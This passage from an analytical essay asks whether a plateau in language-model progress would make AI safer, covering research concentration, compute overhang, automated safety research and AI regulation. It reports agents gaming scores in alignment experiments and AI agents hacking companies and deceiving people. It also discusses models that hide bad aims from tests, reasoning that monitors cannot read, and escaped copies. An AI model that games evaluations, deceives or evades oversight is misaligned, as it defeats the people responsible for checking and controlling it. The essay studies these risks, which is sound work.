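Automated researchers would inherit a field that already gives much of its attention to one approach. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 7.2 million English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most prominent keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers were spread across the keywords. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 if a few get nearly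 all of it. It stayed roughly flat until 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. AI's share of the papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

Lu and colleagues then followed 3.7 million authors and found 918,862 moves between AI, computer systems and theory. Just under 54% ended in AI, only slightly more than the 50% that could have ended there if as many people had left AI as joined it. The figure implies a net gain of at least 70,000 moves over 36 years. Their definition of AI is also very broad and includes face recognition, fuzzy logic and route planning for robots, so many of the people who moved may have had nothing to do with language models.

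Peer review seems to have become harder too. Across 73,089 reviews from 45 venues, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. If unsure reviewers prefer familiar methods, this drop will hurt unusual ideas most, but the scores don't show whether reviewers had that preference.

The study's main claim is that each breakthrough uses up the variety of ideas that the next might come from. To test this, Lu and colleagues treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. They counted a noun as established in a year if it appeared in at least ten papers in that year and the next, and as dead after three years below that standard. The number of living nouns grew after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that popularised deep learning, and again after the Transformer. Each time, the number later fell below the curve they had fitted to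 it, and the second fall was steeper. They found a similar cycle in structural biology, after advances in electron microscopy and after AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

This evidence of exhaustion is much weaker than the evidence that attention has narrowed. As Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026) points out, researchers can describe a new idea in old words, or may use a fashionable word for something that isn't new. The data also leave out unpublished work inside companies, where much of the search for a new paradigm probably happens. The Transformer spread while investment and computing power were growing, so the study can't show which of the three narrowed the field.

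Another problem is that each fitted curve has six adjustable values, while the cycle from 2012 to 2017 covers only about six years of data, so a curve could match almost any pattern. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion about language models.

An older study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), found a similar concentration in citations. The top 20% of AI papers received about 80% of citations. In every discipline the study covered, citations were spread less evenly among AI papers than among other papers. James Evans worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

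Automation could make the narrowing worse. A million copies of one model might explore fewer directions than ten thousand people who all work on the same approach. Their shared training would tend to make the copies favor the same proposals, and if another copy graded those proposals, it would probably favor them too.

Lu and colleagues simulated a milder version of this problem with 100 scientists, five of whom wrote far more papers than the rest. When the scientists who submitted the most papers also did the most reviewing, accepted papers clustered around the tastes of those five. The researchers chose the settings by hand and offer the result only as an illustration, but it suggests that whoever designs the grader for an automated loop would strongly influence which ideas the loop explores.

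AI agents are also easier to direct than people. A company could assign ten thousand agents a different neglected paper each and forbid them to return to the Transformer. Human researchers avoid such work partly because a failed project can damage their careers, a concern that doesn't apply to agents. Automation would therefore narrow the search only if companies let it, which they might do if they are racing each other.

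### Where would the money go?

While routine research still produces gains, a company that assigns chips to an uncertain new idea gives up more reliable improvements. Automation makes routine research more productive, so the company gives up even more by diverting those chips. The share of effort devoted to finding a new paradigm could therefore fall just before a plateau, even as companies spend more on research overall.

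Alexander goes further and expects frontier companies not to risk new paradigms while scaling works. Recent hiring suggests otherwise. In June 2026, OpenAI recruited Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, to lead its research on model architecture. Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026) reports that Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 for a deal that brought Shazeer and some colleagues back from his company, Character.AI. The article also describes a growing belief in the industry that the next generation can't just be a larger Transformer, partly because Transformers are poor at tracking a changing situation. Companies are willing to pay for people who might find something better, but architecture research can also mean making the Transformer more efficient, which would keep the current paradigm in place.

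Once a plateau became obvious, routine research would offer little, so companies would have a strong reason to search for a new paradigm. But they might also have less money for research. Suppose a company had been spending 2% of its research budget on the search. If the budget halves but the company raises that share to 10%, the search gets two and a half times as much money as before. If the budget falls by 90%, the search gets half as much as before, even at the 10% share.

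Managers might not make that switch. Huxiu puts OpenAI's expected net loss for 2025 at roughly $39 billion and says the company is under pressure to show that it leads before it goes public. If investors lost patience with a company in that position, it might cut its most speculative research first and focus on selling the models it already had.

Investors might instead move their money to people with other approaches. Neural networks were a minority interest for decades before they became the dominant approach, so the next successful idea could also come from outside the largest companies. Small laboratories would benefit from cheap automated engineers, and if demand for training runs fell, they could probably rent chips for less. If the remaining money went to a wider range of ideas, a fall in total spending might do little harm to the search, or even help it. No one knows how investors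 would respond, because AI companies have never depended on this much outside money.

### A rough calculation

The combined effect depends on how much of the search AI can speed up and how much effort the search receives. Suppose finding a new paradigm would take ten years at the old pace, and AI makes 70% of the work, such as coding and running experiments, 20 times as fast, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The seven years of work that AI speeds up shrink to about four months, and the other three years stay the same. The search then takes about 3.35 years, which is about three times as fast.

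By Amdahl's law, even unlimited help with 70% of the work could make the search at most 3.3 times as fast. If AI could speed up 95% of the work 20-fold, the search would go ten times as fast and take just under a year.

Now suppose the share of research effort devoted to new paradigms falls from 10% to 2%, while total effort stays the same. If progress is proportional to effort, this change alone makes the search five times slower. Combined with the threefold gain, it leaves the search at 0.6 of its old speed, so the ten-year search takes almost 17 years. The table shows the speed for these and other cases, with the old speed as 1.

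| Part of the search that AI makes 20 times as fast | Share of effort stays at 10% | Share falls to 2% | Share rises to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| 70% | 3.0 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| 95% | 10.3 | 2.1 | 30.8 |

The middle column is most likely to apply while routine research is still advancing quickly, and the right-hand column once everyone accepts that it has stalled. The same company could therefore go from searching more slowly than today to searching several times faster. If automation used up the routine gains within a year or two, the company might lose little time to the slower search.

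Losing effort may also slow the search less than the table suggests, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If progress grows only with the square root of effort (a λ of 0.5 in the earlier growth equation), the cut from 10% to 2% slows the search 2.2-fold instead of fivefold. With the threefold gain from automation, the search would then be 1.3 times as fast as before.

These differences have a large effect on how long a plateau might last. If breakthroughs as large as the Transformer arrive once every nine years on average, the chance of one within three years is 28%. That chance rises to 63% if the search goes three times as fast, and to about 97% if it goes ten times as fast. It falls to 18% if the search slows to 0.6 of its old rate.

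None of the inputs has been measured. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up covers only well-specified tasks, so it is some evidence about the work that AI can speed up but very little about the rest. Lu and colleagues measured the attention given to AI as a whole in published papers, which is very different from the share that companies devote to replacing their own recipe. The 10% and 2% are guesses, and companies would disagree about which projects to count.

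The overall speedup depends mostly on how much of the search AI can't speed up. If AI makes the rest 20 times as fast, cutting that share from 30% to 5% raises the overall speedup from three times to ten. Keeping the share at 30% and making the rest 1,000 times as fast raises it only from 3.0 to 3.3. Opinions about that share are not very stable, even among people who have thought hard about it. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* admits that his median estimate for superintelligence has been either decades or less than ten years, depending on whom he had talked to most recently. Patel revised his forecast by years within a few months.

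## How dangerous would a new paradigm be if it arrived after a plateau?

By the time somebody found a new paradigm, AI companies would already have the data centres, practice tasks and automated engineers to scale it up, so the change could be abrupt. Their safety methods might be less ready, because researchers designed most of them for language models.

### How much hardware would be waiting?

A compute overhang is computing hardware already in place that a new method could exploit at once. A one-gigawatt data centre with 500,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful calculations a second, would do 5 × 10^20 a second in total. What a new method could do with that capacity depends on how much computing it needs. In the debate that followed *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, one commenter estimated that a person's brain does roughly 3 × 10^23 calculations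 in a lifetime. The data centre could do as many in ten minutes. Spread over 30 years, they come to about 3 × 10^14 a second, so if a new method needed as much computing as the brain, the same chips could run about 1.6 million systems at human speed.

| Computing the new method needs | Time for one lifetime of training | Copies running at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the brain estimate | 10 minutes | 1.6 million |
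| 1,000 times as much | 1 week | 1,600 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 19 years | 1 or 2 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A new method could be very inefficient at first and still benefit from the overhang, but if it needed a million times the brain's computing power, the existing hardware would hardly help.

In practice, training would take longer than ten minutes, because many steps in learning have to happen in order. Byrnes expects it to take a couple of weeks. In the most efficient case, the data centre could complete about 2,000 lifetime-sized runs in those two weeks, each testing a different version of the method.

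During a plateau, the chips would be serving customers and running routine experiments, but a company would probably reassign them quickly to a method that clearly learned better. It is less certain that the chips would suit the method. Another commenter thinks the brain depends on dense long-distance connections, which would make moving data a bigger bottleneck than arithmetic. Engineers might then need months or years to make the method run well.

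The company could also train the new system on the millions of practice tasks it had built for language models. Answers to these tasks are checked automatically, so the company would soon know whether the system learned faster than its predecessors.

### Byrnes's argument for a sudden jump

Byrnes believes that language models will never become superintelligent, however much training they get. He doesn't defend this in the essay, but a plateau would be consistent with it. He thinks these models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and he cites the human brain as evidence that such a core exists. The cortex consists of roughly the same circuit repeated about 100 million times, and in his view it starts out knowing almost nothing and has to learn. The instructions for building a brain fit into a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors separated from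 those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and space rockets. A person can also learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours, without anyone running a research project first.

Byrnes guesses, based on his views about what the brain computes, that one gaming graphics card could train and run a human-level system. That would take less than a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips, which are cheap to rent and almost impossible to track.

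Byrnes's most unusual claim is that most of the research on a brain-like system would happen before it could do anything that language models can't, while few people were paying attention. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, which quickly gives them a lot of human knowledge but helps them less in going beyond it. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Reaching the level of a skilled player was hard, but going far past that level took little extra work.

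Byrnes thinks that once the system did something impressive, making it superintelligent would take between zero and 30 person-years of further work. He says *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. He expects the transition to take two years at most, and a single training run might be enough. Developers could give the system more neurons, run it faster, or copy it and merge what the copies had learned.

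This jump does not require the system to improve itself. Byrnes thinks an AI good enough at AI research to do that would already be good at everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of the jump. He also doubts that the developers would release a product first, because engineers could spend that time making the system much better. Superintelligence might therefore appear when language models were cheap and familiar but hardly anyone had used their successor.

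### Would weaker versions come first?

Most technologies start out poor and improve gradually. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where a lot of money can be made, but they do happen, as with Bitcoin or wheels on suitcases. A simple idea can also go undiscovered for a long time. His example is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

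In the most detailed objection to the essay, a commenter argued that researchers would first build an incomplete version of the new method and combine it with language models. This early version would need enormous computing power. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody with a much larger cluster would have automated big parts of AI research. Byrnes had already addressed this kind of objection in the essay. He wrote that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle let the incomplete version do impressive things but kept it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he couldn't think of one. The commenter answered that the obstacle would be inefficiency, since an early version might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, and closing that gap could take years.

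A second commenter argued that evolution works by small improvements, so if the brain's method combines, say, 20 innovations, each must have been useful when it appeared. Researchers might find a few of them, build a mediocre or very expensive general intelligence, and then spend years finding the rest. But Byrnes thinks a system missing important parts would fail to do anything new, so it would stay unimpressive until it was nearly complete. Another participant compared this to copying a modern steam engine one part at a time. Every earlier steam engine worked, but the copy may not run until the last part is in place.

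They also disagreed about whether imitation would help. Byrnes imagines giving Alice an extra brain module that makes her repeat whatever she hears Bob say, and he thinks it would get in the way of her understanding. The first commenter answered that developers could find other uses for human data, and that any benefit would make systems usable earlier and at a lower level of capability. This is plausible, since companies at a plateau would have excellent language models and good reason to try combining them with something new.

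The commenter estimated that Go programs needed 30 to 300 times as much computing to climb from skilled human play to far beyond the best human player. The commenter expects AI in general to improve more slowly around the level of top human experts, gaining about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computing. If that rate held for the whole climb, which covers 5.5 standard deviations, the climb would take almost 40,000 times as much computing.

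After a plateau, even that increase might not cause much delay. If the first impressive version ran on ten chips, the 500,000 in the data centre described above would allow a 50,000-fold increase. But if it already filled the data centre, further progress would have to wait for new chips or better algorithms. So the speed of the jump depends heavily on how much hardware the first impressive version needs, and Byrnes's low figure rests on contested opinions about the brain.

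The automated workforce also makes a quick transition more likely. Even 2 million automated researchers, the lowest estimate from Chan and colleagues, could supply 30 person-years of labour in eight minutes and a million person-years in six months. Experiments would take longer, and automated researchers might still lack judgement. But they are best at work that can be checked, such as making a working method faster and more reliable. A transition lasting months therefore seems plausible even if Byrnes is wrong about the gaming card.

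Outsiders might not see a new paradigm coming. Byrnes expects the new method to look like probabilistic programming does today, a small field with a few successes and some enthusiasts. During a plateau, though, companies would search hard for such a method and could test how fast each candidate learned unfamiliar tasks, so somebody would probably notice it earlier than he expects.

Early notice could also start a race. In the debate about Byrnes's essay, a commenter estimated that a lifetime-sized training run would cost about $200,000 in 2025 and $30,000 within five years. Many university laboratories could afford that. Byrnes thinks that careful, gradual development would require one group to be far ahead and keep its method secret, and that even this would gain only months.

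### What would the new system aim for?

Byrnes expects a brain-like system to be deceptive and indifferent to people unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough first. Language models begin by imitating human text, so they pick up many ordinary human habits, including some good ones. A system that learned mainly from rewards would not start with those habits. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns to play games. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and would never start to care about justice.

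Developers would therefore have to design a reward that produced good aims. If they trained the system very thoroughly on that reward, the system would learn to exploit any flaw in the reward. If they stopped earlier, its aims would depend on chance details of its training and might change as it learned new concepts. People have innate social drives that usually make them care about others to some degree, and Byrnes studies how those drives work in the hope of building something similar.

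This contrast with language models is partly a matter of degree, because developers already train language models heavily with rewards. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a score. A successor trained less by imitation and more by reward would probably have a worse version of the same fault. But a system that kept a language model at its core might also keep many of that model's human habits.

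In June 2026, Byrnes said he regretted having used the word "plateau" for the limits of language models. Each version of Stockfish easily beats the one before, he noted, but chess programs won't take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things but always be bad at others that a takeover would require. He would bet that they won't take over or kill everyone unless they become properly superintelligent, though he finds it hard to be sure. In his view, a lasting limit makes language models less dangerous but does little to reduce the danger from whatever paradigm comes next. He also thinks it makes little difference to the alignment problem whether people or language models invent that paradigm.

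### Safety research that a machine can score

During a plateau, companies could use their automated researchers for safety research. Chan and colleagues mention an experiment in which AI systems outperformed people at this work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a small version of a central safety problem, which is how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

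In the experiment, a weak language model with half a billion parameters stood in for the human supervisor, and a stronger model with 4 billion parameters stood in for the smarter AI. The weak model judged which of two chatbot replies was better and made many mistakes. The agents had to train the strong model using only those judgements. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and training on correct answers would bring the strong model to 80%, a score of 0.5 means that the strong model is right 70% of the time.

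Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined hours of work at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent worked in an isolated environment but could share findings and code. They did much better when each started with a different, loosely described direction, because without one they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

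The comparison is less one-sided than the scores suggest. Two people tuned older methods for a week, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on other subjects, mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, but the second failed on coding. When they tried one of the agents' top-scoring methods on a production-scale Claude model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

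The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answers were correct. Others noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so they could ignore the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in safety research is moving from having ideas to designing measurements that agents can't game.

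A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. It gave agents ten known faults to fix in small language models, including deception, flattery and obedience to instructions hidden in documents. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The gap to a perfect score shrank by anywhere from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

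For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas before submitting them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers also found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' attempts, mostly resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

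In the test most relevant to a plateau, a weaker model aligned a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 examples, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the two models were close in ability, at 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and both were language models. A new paradigm could differ far more from its predecessor in both ability and kind.

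### Safety research without a score

Both experiments worked because a computer could grade the result. Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. There is no benchmark for a fault that nobody has noticed, and some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment on them slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

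Judging whether a model's aims are good is harder still. An honest model and one that is waiting for a better opportunity to act on bad aims could both behave perfectly in every test. Any score based on their behaviour would be the same, so even a million automated researchers would have no score to optimise that separates the two. If the researchers tried to satisfy human reviewers instead, they might get better at writing persuasive arguments. Byrnes notes that wrong ideas about alignment already impress people.

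Researchers could make part of this problem checkable by training some models to pursue a hidden aim, then scoring automated researchers on finding it. This would reward better detection methods, although a planted aim may be easier to find than one that developed on its own. Progress on the rest of the problem would depend on people who can judge an argument without a score, and automation would do little to increase their number.

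Waiting for the new system to help with its own alignment is risky. Byrnes expects that once it could contribute to alignment research, it would find inventing superintelligence much easier, because that would take only a bit more iteration on a method that already worked, while alignment would still need difficult conceptual work. He welcomes help from language models before then but expects them to remain productivity tools. The experiments at Anthropic are evidence against that expectation for measurable problems, but not yet for conceptual ones.

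### Which safety methods would carry over?

Training on written principles depends heavily on how language models learn. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a published constitution that describes how it should behave. Pretraining has already taught the model what honesty looks like in thousands of situations, and further training makes it act that way more consistently. A brain-like system might understand the same document without adopting its principles, just as a person can understand a religion without believing. The method would work better on a successor that started from a language model.

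Reading a model's reasoning is even more fragile, because a successor might do the same thinking without words, in internal signals that no person or monitoring model could read. Developers could require written explanations, but those might have little to do with how the system reached its decision.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, would partly carry over. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, one of the agents' methods searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separated correct answers from incorrect ones, and reached a score of 0.93. Researchers could try this technique on almost any neural network. But they would have to redo their maps of what each part of a particular model does, and the new maps would go out of date if the system kept learning while people used it.

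Testing would remain possible because it only requires watching what a system does. Companies could reuse many of their simulated workplaces and traps, along with the software that runs them. But the results would go out of date sooner. Byrnes points out that a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. A safety test in March would be poor evidence about the same system in June, so evaluators would have to keep testing it for as long as anyone used it.

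Security depends less on the kind of AI than other safeguards do. Isolated networks, limited permissions and careful control of passwords would restrict any system, at least until it was capable enough to get around them. But today's frontier models are easier to contain partly because a stolen or escaped copy needs expensive servers. If a successor could run on a gaming graphics card, a single copy would be much harder to contain.

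Institutional practices such as outside reviews, incident reports and rules about who can stop a training run could carry over almost unchanged if the same companies built the successor, but they would be of little use if a small group built it first. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence from scratch once the method was known. He also complains that researchers trying to replace language models often describe their work as safer or more controllable, and he thinks most of them sincerely believe it. After several years of trouble with language models, regulators and the public might well believe it too.

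### When would a plateau make AI safer?

A plateau would not necessarily be safer than continued progress. It would give researchers more time to prepare, but they might understand the paradigm that followed less well than they understand language models. If language models led straight to superintelligence, researchers would be dealing with a familiar kind of system that still wrote out some of its reasoning.

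That trade is most favourable if the successor develops from language models, for example by adding a way to keep learning while in use, because most existing safety methods would still work to some extent. It is also favourable if early versions need a large data centre, because few organisations could build them and people would have a chance to study weak versions before strong ones. In those cases, several years of automated work on measurable faults would be a real gain.

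If Byrnes is right, much of that work would be wasted on the wrong kind of system. A longer plateau could also make the new paradigm's arrival more abrupt. At the 1.4-fold annual improvement in hardware prices mentioned earlier, the same money would buy about five times as much computing after five years and 29 times as much after ten. More groups could then afford the new method, and each could scale it further from the start.

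The plateau would still be valuable if researchers spent enough of it on problems that don't depend on language models. Byrnes wants them to work out alignment and procedures for testing AI in isolation before the next paradigm looks important, since there may be no time afterwards. Automated researchers could help by training thousands of small reward-driven agents in simulated worlds and checking what each one pursues when its surroundings change. Small agents might behave differently from a superhuman one, but studying them would probably teach researchers more about a brain-like successor than another year of fixing problems in chatbots.

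## What could governments and companies do in the time a plateau gives?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he believes one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a pause in AI development made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive people much. He compares studying those models' faults to learning about human psychology from bacteria, and thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models.

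A plateau could provide those years without anyone having to agree to stop. But the next important system might be of a kind nobody has studied, whereas during a pause companies would know roughly what their next model was going to be like.

### Rules that stay up to date

Suppose a company replaces its best model every three months, and a government agency needs six months to investigate a serious incident. By the time the agency publishes its findings, the company has replaced the model twice and can say that the new one behaves differently. If similar models stay in service for three years, the findings remain useful for another two and a half years.

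Evidence would also improve as incidents accumulate. In September 2026, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws. They described agents that had hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and called this behaviour a "warning shot". A few incidents can show that a danger exists, but not how common it is or what causes it. After several years with similar models, an agency might have thousands of reports and could work out which kinds of access usually precede incidents. Air accident investigators learn this way from aircraft that fly for decades.

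Evaluators could also catch up by running tests that last for months and repeating them on the same model. Such tests make little sense when a new model is about to replace the one being tested. Toner and colleagues point out that society might get some extra time even without a plateau. If systems that automate AI research need a lot of new data before they can do other work, their effects outside AI companies will come later, and governments could act before then.

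### Why the time might be wasted

Politicians may lose interest. In October 2026, while progress was accelerating, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington was already losing patience with AI leaders and had begun to see them as a political liability. On 30 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on AI within hours of each other. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House.

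A quiet year would probably make legislation even less urgent. But the usual objection to regulating AI is that it would slow companies down, which would matter less if they had already slowed down on their own.

A plateau would also make some warnings look foolish. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. If progress levels off before agents can do that, his opponents will quote the prediction for years. They would be right that the danger had not arrived by then, but that would be little evidence about the danger from the next paradigm.

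Meanwhile, more developers would reach the capabilities that only a few regulated companies have now, especially through open-weight models. New York's law, for example, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a much smaller company could eventually publish an equally capable model without being covered.

Nobody will know how long the plateau will last. If we use the earlier figures of one breakthrough every nine years and a search three times as fast, there is a 28% chance that the plateau ends within a year and a 4% chance that it lasts more than ten. Without that speed-up, the chances are 11% and 33%. A government can't use these figures to choose between a one-year plan and a ten-year plan.

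### The legal calendar

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* says it has the same transparency requirements as the other two laws but adds outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. The audits start in 2028.

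The European Union's AI Act also sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Suppose a plateau begins in January 2028. The table shows how long each set of rules would have been running when it ended.

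| Rules | One-year plateau | Three-year plateau | Ten-year plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 3 years | 5 years | 12 years |
| New York's RAISE Act | 2 years | 4 years | 11 years |
| Illinois audits | 1 annual round | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
| EU high-risk duties, first group | 13 months | 3 years 1 month | 10 years 1 month |
| EU high-risk duties, second group | 5 months | 2 years 5 months | 9 years 5 months |

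In a one-year plateau, governments would have to rely on existing laws, because the clearest signs of a plateau take about a year to appear and it could end before anyone was sure it had begun. A three-year plateau would leave time for a simple new law, since California took only about a year to get SB 53 from a first bill into force. The EU's AI Act is taking much longer. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the first high-risk duties will apply six years and eight months later. A similar process started in January 2028 would bring rules into force in September 2034, which would help only in a very long plateau.

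Governments learn little from these laws about research inside companies. The EU's high-risk duties apply to systems that are sold or put to use, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before that point. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But a company could comply without revealing how much of its research is done by AI or whether progress is speeding up. Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, either don't cover automated research adequately or don't specify what to measure.

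One reason may be that lawmakers have mostly written existing practice into law. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules, the American think tank CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did passed. If that pattern continues, laws will probably require figures on automated research only after several companies routinely publish them.

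Congress could also change this timetable. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill from a Republican and a Democratic member of the House, would combine safety rules for frontier AI with limits on state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as the company's proposed framework. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so the bill's final form is hard to predict. A weak federal law that replaced the three state laws would be especially harmful just before a plateau, because governments would lose years of incident reports and audits.

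### Getting figures out of the companies

The first of Chan and colleagues' three priorities is visibility. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much AI research is automated, how fast algorithms are improving, how people supervise the automated work and what goes wrong. Companies would also report how they split their research spending, which researchers need to know to estimate r. Such reports would be fairly cheap, and companies could start sending them within months. Independent evaluators could examine models before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company, as government inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.

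*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers spend their time, what permissions AI agents have and how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. It also suggests confidential reports to governments on those decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, companies' use of computing power, and capital's share of research spending. Outside organisations could estimate some of these figures from public information.

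Most of these metrics track how far automation has gone, so a government could use them to detect a plateau only if it compared them with the models' progress on new and difficult tests. It would also be useful to ask companies how much computing power they use for systems that aren't built in the usual way, a figure that isn't on the list. A sudden increase in it could be the first sign that a company had found a promising alternative.

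Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments might collect some figures only as industry-wide totals, to protect commercial secrets. Totals would be adequate for tracking automation in general but poor for spotting a new paradigm. If one of five equal-sized companies doubled its rate of progress while the others stayed the same, the industry average would rise by only 20%, so at least one agency or auditor needs to see each company's own numbers.

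A useful idea for a plateau is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking automated research needs and how much it gets. Suppose AI agents make 10,000 research decisions a week that should be checked, and staff check 6,000 of them, leaving a gap of 4,000. If general ability levels off and the company cuts half its research staff to save money, the remaining staff can check only 3,000. The gap grows to 7,000 even though no model has become more capable, so a regulator who monitored only the models would miss the change.

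### Would speed limits still matter?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A plateau would be a convenient time to build such tools because companies would lose little by testing them, though few people would feel any need for them then.

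Amodei's plan is more detailed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposes five principles for legislation. An investor's newsletter by Parekh (2026) summarises them:

1. Companies at or near the frontier would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
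2. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block internal training as well as releases.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.
4. Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Models above certain capability thresholds could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

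Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days. With three-month training runs, a 60-day wait would cut model generations from about four a year to 2.4, and a 90-day wait to two. The actual effect would be smaller, because the company could begin the next model with help from the previous one.

Developers would give up almost nothing by following the waiting rule during a plateau, since no new model would be significantly more capable than the last. The rule would also have almost no effect until a new paradigm arrived. It could then be very valuable, because developers would have to wait two or three months before using the first impressive version of the new system to help design a better one.

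However, the rule restricts the new system but not the older models that already do the company's research. During the 90 days, millions of automated researchers could keep improving the new system, which, according to Steven Byrnes, would need little further work to become superintelligent. The power to block training would therefore be better protection than the wait. Alternatively, lawmakers could extend the wait to cover all work that makes the new system more capable, whoever does it.

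Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version of the rule. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model to make future models more capable, though safety research can continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The company has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments, so the company could drop them. It would have less commercial reason to do so during a plateau, because a two-week delay matters little when competitors are not advancing either.

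David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, but the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes an earlier dispute in which he warned that a regulator would create long approval queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China, which would not accept the same limits.

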